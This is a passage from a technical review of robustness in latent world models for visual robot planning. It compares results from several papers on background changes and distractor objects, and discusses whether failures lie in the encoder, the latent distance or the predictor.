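Toso and colleagues trained on 2,000 random PointMaze trajectories and tested five visual changes, four to the background and one that added moving coloured dots. As a baseline, they trained another DINO-WM with domain randomisation, varying the background colours and gradients in 40% of the training data. They report each model's drop in success relative to its clean score. The table shows the corresponding success rates in percent.

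| Model | Clean | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80 | 72 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 78 |
| DINO-WM, randomised | 82 | 82 | 82 | 68 | 64 | 82 |
| Filter on DINOv2 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Filter on iBOT | 72 | 70 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Filter on SimDINOv2 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| Filter, encoder from scratch | 68 | 44 | 70 | 26 | 36 | 64 |

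DINO-WM lost 10% to 40% of its clean success under the new backgrounds, which is much better evidence of fragility than the recoloured Push-T scenes provide. Domain randomisation reduced the loss to between 0% and 22%. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so randomisation can't have changed its latents, and the improvement must have come from the predictor. The filtered model lost almost nothing, although it was trained without the randomised backgrounds.

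Each score comes from 50 episodes, so a success rate near 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The filtered model's apparent gain under a large colour change, from 78% to 86%, is well within that range. DINO-WM's fall from 80% to 48% is much too large to be due to chance. The filter's lead over domain randomisation on the large gradient, 78% against 64%, is less certain. Toso and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

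The filtered model receives readings of the ball's state along with the camera image. A new background can't change these readings, so the test is easier than planning from the camera alone. The planner still needs a usable goal latent, which comes from an image.

On Push-T, the filter improved robustness but may have cost some clean performance.

| Model | Clean | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots |
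|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 48 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Filter on DINOv2 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 32 | 30 |

Averaged over the five visual changes, the filtered model had a success rate of 33% and DINO-WM 25%. The filtered model was clearly ahead with large colour changes and moving dots, but about equal to DINO-WM under the milder changes. Toso and colleagues emphasise that the filtered model lost an average of 7.8% of its clean success, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM, but these figures exaggerate the difference because DINO-WM started higher. Its 12-point lead in the clean setting could be due to chance, with 50 episodes.

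Both models did far worse on clean Push-T than the 94% that Maes and colleagues measured for DINO-WM. The main text gives the training set size as only 1,000 samples, while an appendix gives 18,500, the number in the original DINO-WM dataset. The low clean scores fit the smaller number better. In either case, DINO-WM's fall from 48% to 14% under a large colour change shows that DINOv2's features don't protect a planner from such changes on this task.

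### What one background can teach

The filtered model's robustness is hard to explain from its training data. Every PointMaze image in that data had the same background, so the loss never compared two images of the same state with different backgrounds. The filter could have had the same loss whether it ignored floor colour or responded strongly to it.

Even with such pairs, the second loss term would not have merged them completely. The two actions a and a′ are drawn independently, so they usually differ and lead to different next states. The loss therefore favors some distance between two latents even when they represent the same state. Action-bisimulation avoids this by comparing what happens after the same action.

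The guard doesn't fill the gap either. Toso and colleagues identified the background component by comparing patches within single images, where floor patches differ from wall patches, but the guard computes its components from the latents in a training batch. If the component reflects differences between images, it can't represent a change of background when every image has the same background. It would more likely represent the ball's position, and exempting that component from the guard could harm the latent.

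The pretrained features must account for part of the robustness to background changes. When the encoder was trained from scratch with the same losses, the model lost 29% of its success on average, and its success rate fell from 68% to 26% under a large colour change. DINOv2 without the filter was also fragile. Pretrained networks may represent floor colour along the same directions that distinguish floor from wall, which would let a filter learn from a single background to suppress those directions. Another possibility is that the filter's last step, which subtracts the average from each patch's 32 numbers and rescales them, happens to cancel much of the change. Training a filter of the same size without the bisimulation term would help separate these explanations from the effect of bisimulation itself, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

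Toso and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let J be the discounted sum of the planning cost over T steps under a fixed policy, and let H be the greatest length of any filtered latent. They prove that for any two DINOv2 latents z and z′,

|J(z) − J(z′)| ≤ 8HT · d(z, z′)

If two images differ only in their background, d is zero, so their planning costs should be the same. But the theorem assumes that the filter reproduces d to within an error ε for every pair of latents, including pairs with backgrounds that were not in the training data. It therefore assumes robustness to new backgrounds instead of proving it. This assumption also conflicts with the guard, because the metric without rewards is zero everywhere, and a filter that reproduced it closely would have nearly collapsed.

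The last step of the proof requires ε to be no larger than d(z, z′). For two images that differ only in background, this holds only if the filter makes no error. Without that step, the same argument bounds the difference in cost by 4HTε. For an unseen background, ε depends on how far the filtered latent moves when only the background changes, and training on a single background does not limit that movement.

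## Whether the encoder, the distance or the prediction fails

Researchers disagree about what to repair when a planner fails in front of a new background. The planning cost, ‖ẑ − e(g)‖², depends on the encoder, the predictor and the distance, and a background could disturb any of them. If the background has disturbed the encoding, the encoder needs better training. If it has produced a latent unlike any in the predictor's training data, a more robust predictor might be enough. If the latent still contains the task state but the background dominates the distance, a different distance measure might be enough.

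Earlier results suggest that the encoder, the distance and the predictor can each fail. With wood-grain backgrounds in Push-T, LeWorldModel's latent contained too little information about the agent's position for any new predictor or distance to recover it, which points to the encoder. Shifting the floor in Reacher's goal image did not change the predictor's input, so the fault lay in the goal latent or the distance. Randomising the training backgrounds helped DINO-WM even though its encoder was frozen, which points to the predictor.

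An encoder that gave the same latent for a given task state against every background would remove all three faults, because the predictor would never receive an unfamiliar latent and the distance would contain no background. Nobody knows how to train such an encoder in general, which is the reason to repair the other components. The line between encoder and distance is also partly a convention. If A is a learned function applied to both latents before comparison, ‖A(e(s)) − A(e(g))‖ can be described as a new distance on the old encoder or as the plain distance on a longer encoder. Under either description, the repair depends on whether the existing latent still contains the task state in a form that A can recover.

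### Training a more tolerant predictor

Huo and colleagues argue that a well-behaved latent space doesn't guarantee robust predictions. Suppose a clean image has latent z, and the same scene with a noisy background has latent z + δ. SIGReg shapes the overall distribution of latents, but it doesn't require the predictor to forecast the same future from z and z + δ. Training on clean recordings doesn't expose the predictor to inputs like z + δ either. LeWorldModel also feeds each prediction back in to compute the next, so an early error can grow.

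Their model, Flow-JEPA, predicts all five future latents together, using a technique called flow matching. Let Z be the true future latents and Z₀ random Gaussian noise of the same size. Training mixes the two,

Z_τ = (1 − τ)Z₀ + τZ

with τ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and teaches a network v to output the direction from the noise to the truth:

L = E‖v(Z_τ, τ, z, a) − (Z − Z₀)‖²

Here z is the current latent and a is the action sequence. SIGReg still prevents collapse. To make a prediction, the model starts from fresh noise and takes eight small steps in the directions that v gives. The network therefore trains on many latents that differ from the recorded ones.

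The table gives success rates in percent, with and without a patch of background noise.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, noisy | Flow-JEPA, clean | Flow-JEPA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 76 | 100 | 96 |
| Reacher | 86 | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Push-T | 96 | 58 | 96 | 90 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 58 | 82 | 66 |
| Mean | 86 | 67 | 92 | 86 |

Push-T provides the best evidence that the predictor matters. For that task, Huo and colleagues froze an encoder already trained with an ordinary predictor, so flow matching can't have made the encoder more robust. Extra search doesn't explain the gain, since LeWorldModel scored 60% under noise and Flow-JEPA 90% when each had ten rounds of search. On the other tasks, the encoder was trained further or from scratch alongside the new predictor, so it may have contributed to the results. Flow-JEPA planned better on OGBench-Cube but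 was no more robust, since both models lost 16 points under noise.

A tolerant predictor helps only while the disturbance is moderate. When the noise patch on Push-T grew from a radius of 10 pixels to 20, Flow-JEPA's success rate fell from 90% to 40%, against 32% for LeWorldModel. At 35 pixels both scored 8%. Each score comes from 50 episodes, and Huo and colleagues tested only noise patches, not new colours or a different table.

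It is also unclear why the method works, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of predicting the whole trajectory at once from that of training with noise. Training adds noise to the future latents but not to the current latent z, which guides the prediction. On Push-T and Reacher, however, Z₀ is centred on the current latent, so the network trains on starting points scattered around it.

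### How much of the error the predictor adds

In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much image noise disturbs the latents before and after prediction. They encoded a clean sequence of images and a noisy copy, applied the same actions to both, and compared the predicted latents. When noise was added to the input images but not the goal image, LeWorldModel's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on Push-T, 41 on Reacher, 26 on Two-Room and 22 on OGBench-Cube.

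An experiment on one Push-T model compared the spread of noisy copies of a scene with the distance to the nearest other clean scene. The median ratio was 1.41 at the encoder and 1.86 after eight predicted steps. The encoder was therefore already mixing up noisy copies with other scenes, and the problem was somewhat worse after prediction. Training on noisy images reduced the ratios to 0.10 and 0.19. Most of the disturbance here arose in the encoder, although a different predictor might still have reduced it.

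The size of the encoder's error only partly predicts how much the noise will change the model's prediction error. An and colleagues forecast this change using the encoder's shift and the divergence after one step. Including the divergence after eight steps as well cut their forecasting error by 56%.

They also proved a bound on the planning cost. If x and x̃ are the final latents predicted from the clean and noisy images under the same plan, the plan's cost changes by at most

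‖x − x̃‖ · (‖x − e(g)‖ + ‖x̃ − e(g)‖)

A plan stays ranked above another if its lead exceeds the sum of their two bounds. Far from the goal, the bound is looser, LeWorldModel's distance is nearly flat and leads are small, so the planner is least protected against noise there.

### Replacing the predictor with a simulator

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) used a simulator as a perfect predictor on 16 robot-arm tasks. The planner always looked five steps ahead. With the simulator, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and 41% when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned world model, it succeeded in 40% at the longer distance, which suggests that prediction was not the main problem there.

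The simulator-based planner used no images and scored each plan by the true distance of the hand, gripper and object from their target values. This removed the encoder and the latent distance as well as prediction errors, so the experiment can't show which of the three components fails. It does isolate another problem, which is that planning five steps ahead is often not enough to tell which plan is best.

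Distractors could not have affected this planner, so a remedy for them would not have raised its 41%. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, however, planning twenty steps ahead instead of five raised the simulator-based planner's success rate from 3.8% to 46.3% with the same amount of computation. The learned-model planner's success rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. With five-step plans, the learned-model planner did better than the simulator-based one, which is possible because the two measured distance differently.

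*IMWM* (2026) describes a cleaner test that replaces the predictor with the true environment and keeps the encoder, latent distance and search budget the same. This planner can still fail, so a perfect predictor is not enough when the search is limited.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, removed the search from the comparison too. For each of 64 starting states per task, they ran the same 300 candidate plans in the simulator. They scored each plan by its predicted latent and by the encoded image of its real outcome, and compared both rankings with the true physical error. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation on Reacher was 0.46 with predicted latents and 0.98 with real outcomes, and on Push-T it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. Prediction errors therefore account for most of the loss in rank correlation on Reacher and some of it on Push-T. On OGBench-Cube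 the correlation was close to zero either way, so latent distance is uninformative there even with perfect predictions.

These scenes contained no distractors, but the analysis suggests how a distractor could affect the predictor. If pⱼ is the predicted latent for plan j, zⱼ the latent of its real outcome, and a bar marks the average over all plans, the mean squared prediction error is

‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

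The first part is an error common to every plan, such as a wrong forecast of a lamp. It changes the difference in cost between plans i and j by 2(p̄ − z̄)·(pᵢ − pⱼ). As with a constant background mismatch, the change is zero if the error is perpendicular to the differences between plans.

In four other model families, the common error was the larger part of the error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans gave a better ranking than correcting only the common error. A background could therefore cause a large prediction error but do less harm than a small error in the effects of actions. In a separate test that carried out the chosen plans with LeWorldModel, however, correcting the common error worked better on Push-T and Reacher.

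### Keeping the encoder and changing the distance

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, makes the strongest case for blaming the distance, although the scenes tested contained no distractors. The squared latent distance in the model had a correlation of only 0.43 with true distance, and far from the goal it decreased as the agent moved farther away. Replacing only the planning cost, without retraining anything, raised success from 26% to 98% for goals 100 steps ahead.

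Jang and Ryoo change the distance by discarding some directions of LeWorldModel's latent. They fit a matrix A that forecasts the next latent from the current one, without using the action. SIGReg pushes the latents toward a standard Gaussian at every step, so if the process is also Gaussian, the next latent z′ follows

z′ | z ~ N(Az, I − AAᵀ)

The eigenvectors of I − AAᵀ are latent directions, and their eigenvalues measure how uncertain each direction's next value is. The planner keeps the k most certain directions, stored as the columns of a matrix U_k, and uses the cost

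C_k = ‖U_kᵀẑ − U_kᵀe(g)‖

Jang and Ryoo restrict A to normal matrices, for which AAᵀ = AᵀA, so that the same directions are most certain at every time horizon. For goals 50 steps ahead, the new cost raised the success rate from 60% to 96.7% on Two-Room and from 42% to 96.7% on a U-shaped PointMaze. Keeping random directions instead gave no comparable gain. The new cost helped little on Push-T, Reacher and OGBench-Cube.

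Jang and Ryoo did not test distractors, but keeping the most predictable directions favours fixed backgrounds, as JEPA training does. The projection would discard a lamp that flickers at random, but it would keep a tablecloth that stays the same throughout an episode and give it priority over the block. If the cloth never varied in the recordings, fitting A would reveal nothing about the effect of a new cloth.

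The projection can also discard useful information. On OGBench-Cube, the 32 most certain directions encoded the cube's horizontal position almost perfectly but nothing about its height.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* instead trains a small network, the adapter, on top of frozen features from I-JEPA, a pretrained vision network. The adapter A transforms each patch of the image separately, and the cost is the average squared difference

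c(s, g) = mean (A(e(s)) − A(e(g)))²

The predictor still uses the original features. Training relies on the order of frames in successful episodes. If frame l came after frame s on the way to goal g, the later frame should have a lower cost by a margin m, so the loss is

max{0, m + c(l, g) − c(s, g)}

The agent starts near each goal, where the original distance is a good enough guide, and then practises from progressively farther away. Some comparisons come from failed episodes that passed near successful routes. The method needs a signal for whether each episode reached its goal, but no labels for progress.

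Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room maze and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. To check the distance without prediction errors, the researchers also scored real rendered images. When they moved the wall and doorway to new places, the adapted cost ordered 85.8% of position pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for the original cost. But walls affect the route, so this doesn't test whether the cost ignores irrelevant changes.

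The loss suggests that training with distractors would teach the adapter to suppress some changing distractors but not fixed ones. Frames s and l come from the same episode, so a fixed tablecloth encoded in its own coordinates adds the same amount to both costs and cancels. A changing distractor can make the later frame look farther from the goal, and training would then push the adapter to suppress it. This might not always be enough to improve planning, since Alrasheed and colleagues found that learned scoring networks did no better than the angle between latents on their robot tasks.

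### Describing a goal by how long it takes to reach

A distance could also ignore appearance altogether and count steps. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its temporal distances from all states:

φ(g) = (s ↦ d*(s, g)), where d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g)

V* is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can earn from s when reaching g earns 1, and γ is the discount factor. If actions are deterministic, d* is the number of steps on the shortest path. In the ring of six places from the discussion of inverse dynamics, the distances to places 0 through 5 are (3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2) from place 3 and (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1) from place 0. These distances distinguish the two places, which a one-step inverse model may merge, and they don't depend on the colour of the walls.

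Park and colleagues proved that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also proved that two goal images of the same underlying state have the same description, whatever outside noise they contain. The second result holds because they define success by the underlying state, so swapping one image for the other doesn't change any of the distances.

In practice, the method has to learn the distances from recordings, a problem the proof does not cover. It trains two encoders so that the product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) approximates a transformed temporal distance, then gives φ(g) to a policy. In training, a goal counts as reached only when the current state equals it. If every episode had a different tablecloth, the recordings would contain no path from one cloth to another, and the learned descriptions of the same arrangement on two cloths could differ.

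The method had the best average score on 13 tasks without images and did at least as well as its competitors on five of seven tasks with images. The only test of outside noise added Gaussian noise to the goals in three environments, and the learned description was more robust than the original goal. Nobody has tested the method with new backgrounds, lighting or moving objects.

A better description of the goal may not help if the problem is in how the agent represents its current state. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned distances with exact ones in simulated mazes. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and neither kind of distance was consistently better in the other three. Adding features of the agent's current position raised success on one large maze from 32% to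 84%. These agents received coordinates instead of images, but the result is a reason to test distractors in the current image separately from distractors in the goal.

### An experiment to separate the three

No published study appears to have compared all three components on the same scenes with distractors. Min and colleagues' method could be extended to do so:

1. Choose a starting state, a goal state and 300 candidate plans. Run every plan in the simulator and record how far the real outcome is from the goal.
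2. Render the starting image, the goal image and all 300 outcome images with the original background and again with a new one.
3. Score each plan by its predicted latent, ‖ẑⱼ − e(g)‖², and by the latent of its real outcome, ‖e(oⱼ) − e(g)‖², where oⱼ is the outcome image.
4. Score the real outcomes again with a learned distance on the same frozen latents.
5. Compare each ranking with the true errors from step 1, and with the same ranking on the original background.

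*PhyLatent* (2026) already applies both formulas in step 3 to failed OGBench-Cube episodes, though without distractors. If a new background worsens the ranking by predicted latents, the other two rankings help identify whether the encoder, the distance or the prediction fails.

| Real outcomes, plain distance | Real outcomes, learned distance | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Predictor |
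| Poor | Good | Distance |
| Poor | Poor | Encoder |

The last row is the least certain, because a learned distance can fail through poor training even when the latent contains the task state. A probe would help check whether the latent contains the object's position. The learned distance should also score predicted latents. In one of Singh's tests, a nonlinear cost trained on encoded images reached only 34% success when the planner applied it to predictions, compared with 70% for a linear cost.

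Tests should add the new background to only the current image, only the goal image, and both. If only the goal image changes, the predictor's input stays the same, so any new error must come from the goal latent or the distance. If both change, the background may cancel out in the distance, but a predictor that removed it from ẑ could create a mismatch with the goal latent.

Comparing the rankings with true errors is essential, because a stable ranking can be consistently wrong. FactorWorld's results suggest this, since rankings became much more stable but planning improved only slightly. Push-T and Reacher are better places to start than OGBench-Cube, where an agent can succeed without seeing the current scene. The imagined plans should also be able to reach the goals, or the planner may fail even if the encoder, distance and prediction all work.

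## Whether an encoder can know what is irrelevant without the task

To repair the encoder, the distance or the predictor, a designer has to decide what the score should ignore. Some researchers think the agent's own experience can determine this before anyone specifies a goal. An early example is *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), which trained an encoder on a robot's unlabelled interactions so that distances to goal images would reflect whether a sequence of actions had reached the goal. Inverse dynamics relies on the same idea, that actions and their effects reveal what matters. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *AD3*, argue that this is most important when a distractor looks just like the agent, since only control can then distinguish the two.

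Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, object that the same item may be the target under one instruction and a distractor under another. Suppose a robot can push a red block or a blue block, and two images differ only in where the blue block is. The distance between the images should be zero if the instruction concerns the red block and large if it concerns the blue block. An encoder that never receives the instruction produces the same two latents in both cases, so the plain distance between them must be wrong for at least one instruction.

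This argument rules out using one distance for every task, but it doesn't rule out using one encoder. The encoder could represent the blocks in separate coordinates, and the distance could then select the relevant ones:

‖M_q(e(s) − e(g))‖

q is the instruction, and M_q keeps some coordinates and discards the rest. The system needs information about the task, but that information can enter after the encoder. The two sides disagree less about a flickering lamp than about the blocks. Hardly any instruction concerns the lamp, so an encoder can usually discard it without knowing the task.

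### Selecting an object with a text query

Shen and colleagues' model, ConfigWM, receives a short text query such as "red ball" along with each image. It works as follows.

1. A DINOv2 network turns the image into patch features without using the query.
2. Three layers taken from a Llama language model combine these features with the query and output new patch features.
3. Contrastive training pulls the output toward the DINOv2 features of a clean image, which shows the queried object and its surroundings without the distractors. It pushes the output away from the targets for other queries about the same image.
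4. With this encoder frozen, a small network reduces its output to 192 numbers, and a predictor like LeWorldModel's learns how actions change them.
5. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image with the same query and minimises the squared latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal.

The query first enters in step 2, so ConfigWM also selects from features that a task-blind network has computed.

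To test it, Shen and colleagues cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into new scenes. They added up to eight balls to Two-Room and up to eight T-shaped blocks to Push-T. For OGBench-Cube, they arranged up to eight extra scenes in a grid with the original, each with its own arm and cube. The table gives success rates in percent. "DINOv2" is a control model that uses frozen DINOv2 features without a query but is otherwise the same as ConfigWM.

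| Task | Model | No distractors | Eight distractors, trained without any | Eight distractors, trained with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Two-Room | DINOv2 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 52.7 |
| Two-Room | ConfigWM | 97.3 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 81.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Push-T | DINOv2 | 58.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Push-T | ConfigWM | 49.3 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
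| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | 80.7 | 44.7 | 52.7 |
| OGBench-Cube | DINOv2 | 81.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| OGBench-Cube | ConfigWM | 83.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 |

When training and testing both used eight distractors, ConfigWM kept an average of 83.8% of its clean success rate, compared with 42.0% for the baselines. These percentages understate the difference because random actions succeed in 30% of Two-Room episodes, 4% of Push-T episodes and 53.3% of OGBench-Cube episodes. ConfigWM kept about 72% of its clean advantage over random actions, while LeWorldModel kept about 5%.

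Training on distractors did not reliably help the other models. It hurt LeWorldModel on Two-Room. On Push-T with one extra block, LeWorldModel scored 4% after training with the distractor and 22% after training without it. The DINOv2 model was an exception on Two-Room, where training with one extra ball raised its score from 47.3% to 93.3%, but the benefit shrank with more balls.

ConfigWM had much more supervision than its competitors. Its encoder learned from about 57 million combinations of an image, a query and a matching clean image, covering every number of distractors, so "trained without any" distractors applies only to the parts after the encoder. The clean images show exactly what to remove, and ordinary robot recordings don't contain that information. ConfigWM also did much worse than LeWorldModel on clean Push-T, at 49.3% against 81.3%.

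The planner depends on the query. When Shen and colleagues named a different object, mean success across the three tasks fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% from random actions. This is expected because the other objects don't respond to the agent. If the latent represents only one of them, every plan should have nearly the same cost.

However, the planning tests never require the query to choose between objects that the agent can control, which is the case that the argument for task queries depends on. The correct query always names the object that the agent controls, and the pasted objects move regardless of what the agent does. Inverse dynamics could in principle make the same selection without any text, as it did when AC-State tracked one agent among nine identical mazes. The comparison doesn't include SMWM or CF-JEPA, the two inverse-dynamics planners that performed best with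 sliding rectangles. A more decisive test would give the agent two blocks that it can push and a query that names one of them. Shen and colleagues showed that changing only the colour in the query changes which block a decoder redraws from the features, but they didn't test planning with two movable blocks.

Shen and colleagues also propose a way to obtain training pairs for real scenes. A vision-language model reads the task description and suggests irrelevant objects, and an image editor adds these to a photograph. After training on such pairs, a linear classifier using the encoder's features located the added objects less accurately (average precision fell by 17.9 percentage points) but located the task's own objects about as well as before. However, the instructions to the vision-language model forbid adding anything that resembles an object in the task, so the encoder might learn to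 remove whatever looks edited in, without using the task description. They did not test planning with these encoders.

### Learning relevance from the reward

Many methods that do well on benchmarks with visual distractors learn what is relevant from the true reward. A goal-image agent can't simply substitute its own reward, because that reward is computed from the encoder's latent distances. If the tablecloth affects the latent distance, it also affects the reward, and an encoder trained to predict that reward would learn to represent the tablecloth.

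Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* why a true reward helps an encoder ignore the background. An encoder that learns to predict the next image may represent the background, because the next image includes it. But if the agent carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance, the rewards depend only on the task state and those actions. Their method, CRESP-T, therefore trains the encoder to predict the probability distribution of the next few rewards from the current image and an action sequence.

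The agents trained in two scenes with different background videos and were tested on new ones. Over six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, CRESP-T averaged 680, compared with 566 for DrQ, 533 for CURL and 186 for DBC, which uses a reward-based bisimulation metric. When colours changed instead, CRESP-T scored 560, and the best of the other three scored 361. With only one training background, however, CRESP-T scored 454 and DrQ 499. Even with a true reward, an encoder seems to need varied backgrounds to learn what it can ignore.

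The newest method of this kind is VIBES, which Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, use in place of Dreamer's image reconstruction. It maximises the expected sum over time of

log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p*(zₜ | history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

where zₜ is the latent at time t. The first predictor, p, sees only the previous latent and action. Its rival, p*, sees all the earlier images, latents and actions. If the previous latent lacks something needed to forecast the next one, the rival does better and the objective falls. The last term requires the latent to predict the reward. Without it, an encoder that gave every image the same latent would do perfectly, since both predictors would be equally accurate. The objective doesn't penalise extra information, so Freed and colleagues add noise to the latent to limit how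 much it can carry.

On the Distracting Control Suite, with changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions, VIBES averaged 701 over six tasks. The test videos did not appear in training. The next best method, an earlier bisimulation-based world model, HRSSM, scored 599, and DreamerV3 scored 277. VIBES's largest lead over HRSSM was on Reacher (930 against 598), in a version where the arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods emphasise what actions influence and so underrepresent the target, which the arm can't move. This fits the earlier warning that controllability is an incomplete guide to relevance.

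They also examined the latents on a cube-lifting task with 88 indoor scenes as backgrounds. For each image, they found the five nearest latents from other episodes. These neighbours shared the image's background 8.0% of the time for VIBES and 40.9% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored backgrounds would score about 1.1%. Yet DreamerV3's policy earned slightly more reward than VIBES's (607 against 562, not a statistically significant difference). As with the augmentation benchmarks, a good policy therefore does not prove that plain distance in its latent space would be a reliable reward.

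VIBES's latents wouldn't necessarily suit goal images either. On Reacher, the encoder placed two images close together if they differed only by a rotation of the arm and target about the centre, because the same actions solve both. If a goal image specified a particular pose, the latent distance to it could therefore be small even when the arm pointed in the wrong direction. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder has to be relearned when the reward changes.

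A true reward may also be insufficient when the distractor is a copy of the agent. AD3 learns two world models, one driven by the agent's actions and the other by the distractor's inferred actions. A network infers the distractor's actions by comparing two successive frames and producing a short code for the changes that the agent's action doesn't explain. Only the first model has to predict the reward, and the policy uses only that model's latent.

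Wang, Wan and colleagues tested this with a second figure moving behind the agent. The two models separated the figures well when the second model received either the distractor's true actions or the inferred code. The models swapped figures when the second model received the agent's actions, and the first model kept both figures when the second received no actions. All four versions learned from the reward, so the reward alone did not separate the figures.

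### Labels for a few factors

Modest supervision can also indicate relevance. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, ask people to compare pairs of images with questions such as which one shows the door open wider. From the answers, an encoder learns to give each labelled factor its own latent coordinate. The user also lists the factors that matter for a class of tasks, and the reward is

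r = −‖e_I(s) − e_I(g)‖²

where e_I contains only the coordinates on that list. This is a simple version of M_q, and unlike most of the reward-trained methods, it uses latent distance to a goal image.

The simulated robot-arm tasks included up to two irrelevant blocks, with random lighting and random colours for the table and the object. The goal images came from a separate set with its own random lighting, so the current image and the goal were usually lit differently. The method learned faster than RIG or Skew-Fit, especially in the more complex scenes. About 1,024 comparisons were generally enough, and Lee and colleagues found that people didn't need to label irrelevant factors such as lighting.

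Two further tests help explain the improvement. A version of Skew-Fit that also learned to predict the exact value of each factor did worse than the new method, even though exact values are stronger supervision than comparisons. Its reward still used the whole latent, so having the right information in the latent was not enough. When Skew-Fit used the new distance as its reward but kept choosing its own practice goals, it improved only slightly on the harder tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from practising relevant goals, as it did with GRIMGEP, which kept agents from practising in front of a television.

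Lee and colleagues also photographed five blocks around a real robot arm under varied lighting, and a person labelled only the block positions. Each position had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.75 with its latent coordinate, so the coordinates tracked the positions only roughly. In simulation with three blocks, the correlation was at least 0.8 with 1,024 correct labels but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when 10% of the labels were wrong. The user can also choose the wrong factors. Lee and colleagues warn that spurious factors could blind the agent to parts of the world. Omitting a relevant factor could be just as serious for a latent-distance reward, because the reward would be the same whether or not the agent got that factor right.

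### Labels for a few actions

Robots could learn from large amounts of video without recorded actions. Latent-action models try to infer a code for the action from each pair of frames, but if people move in the background, the code may describe their movement instead of the agent's. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025), using true action labels for at most 2.5% of the data made the resulting policies 4.2 times as successful on average. These policies reached 44% of the performance of a policy trained with every action label.

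A robot that records its own actions already has action labels, which favours the view that experience can reveal relevance. But how much the labels improve latent distance depends on how training uses them. Nikulin and colleagues trained decoders on the finished encoders and found that the multi-step inverse model had discarded the background and the agent's colour. The latent-action models had kept both, even with action labels, though the labels made their inferred actions more useful. These models also have to predict the next latent, which is easier with a code that captures background motion.

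A later paper by the same group, *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026), replaces the action labels with a text prompt. The prompt tells a vision-language model to ignore distractors, and the model's internal representation becomes the training target. This raised success rates up to sixfold on a distracting version of MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. The results varied considerably between vision-language models, and some newer ones did worse than older ones. General knowledge may be enough to identify a passer-by as irrelevant, but if the task could involve either of two blocks, the prompt would have to name one.

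### What goal images reveal about relevance

A goal image describes the task, and comparing it with the current image suggests what should change. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) uses this comparison to train a world model. Its latent depends on both images, and its decoder reconstructs the difference between them instead of a whole image. The paper found that this made predictions more accurate in the areas that mattered for later tasks. A background that matches in both images cancels out, but one goal image can't show whether the user intended the remaining differences, such as a new tablecloth or arm pose.

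Several goal images could provide this information. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) describes a goal as a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. One way to apply this idea to latents is to encode several goal images, calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ, and use the cost

C = (ẑ − μ)ᵀ(Σ + εI)⁻¹(ẑ − μ)

where ẑ is the predicted latent, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. This cost gives less weight to directions in which the goal images differ. Suppose the latent is (x, b), where x is the block's position and b the background, and the variances after adding ε are 0.01 for x and 4 for b. If the block is one unit from its goal against an average background, the cost is 100. If the block is at its goal but the background is two units from average, the cost is 1. The plain squared distances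 are 1 and 4, which put the two states in the wrong order.

The same cost could express relations between objects. For example, Xie and colleagues' task is to put a fork to the right of a plate. Five photographs could show the plate in different places with the fork always 10 cm to its right, so that each object's position varies but the offset doesn't. If the latent represents both positions linearly, the covariance is small in the direction that changes the offset, and the cost is low for the correct arrangement wherever the plate is. This would work only if the encoder kept the plate, and an encoder trained with inverse dynamics might discard it if the robot can't move it.

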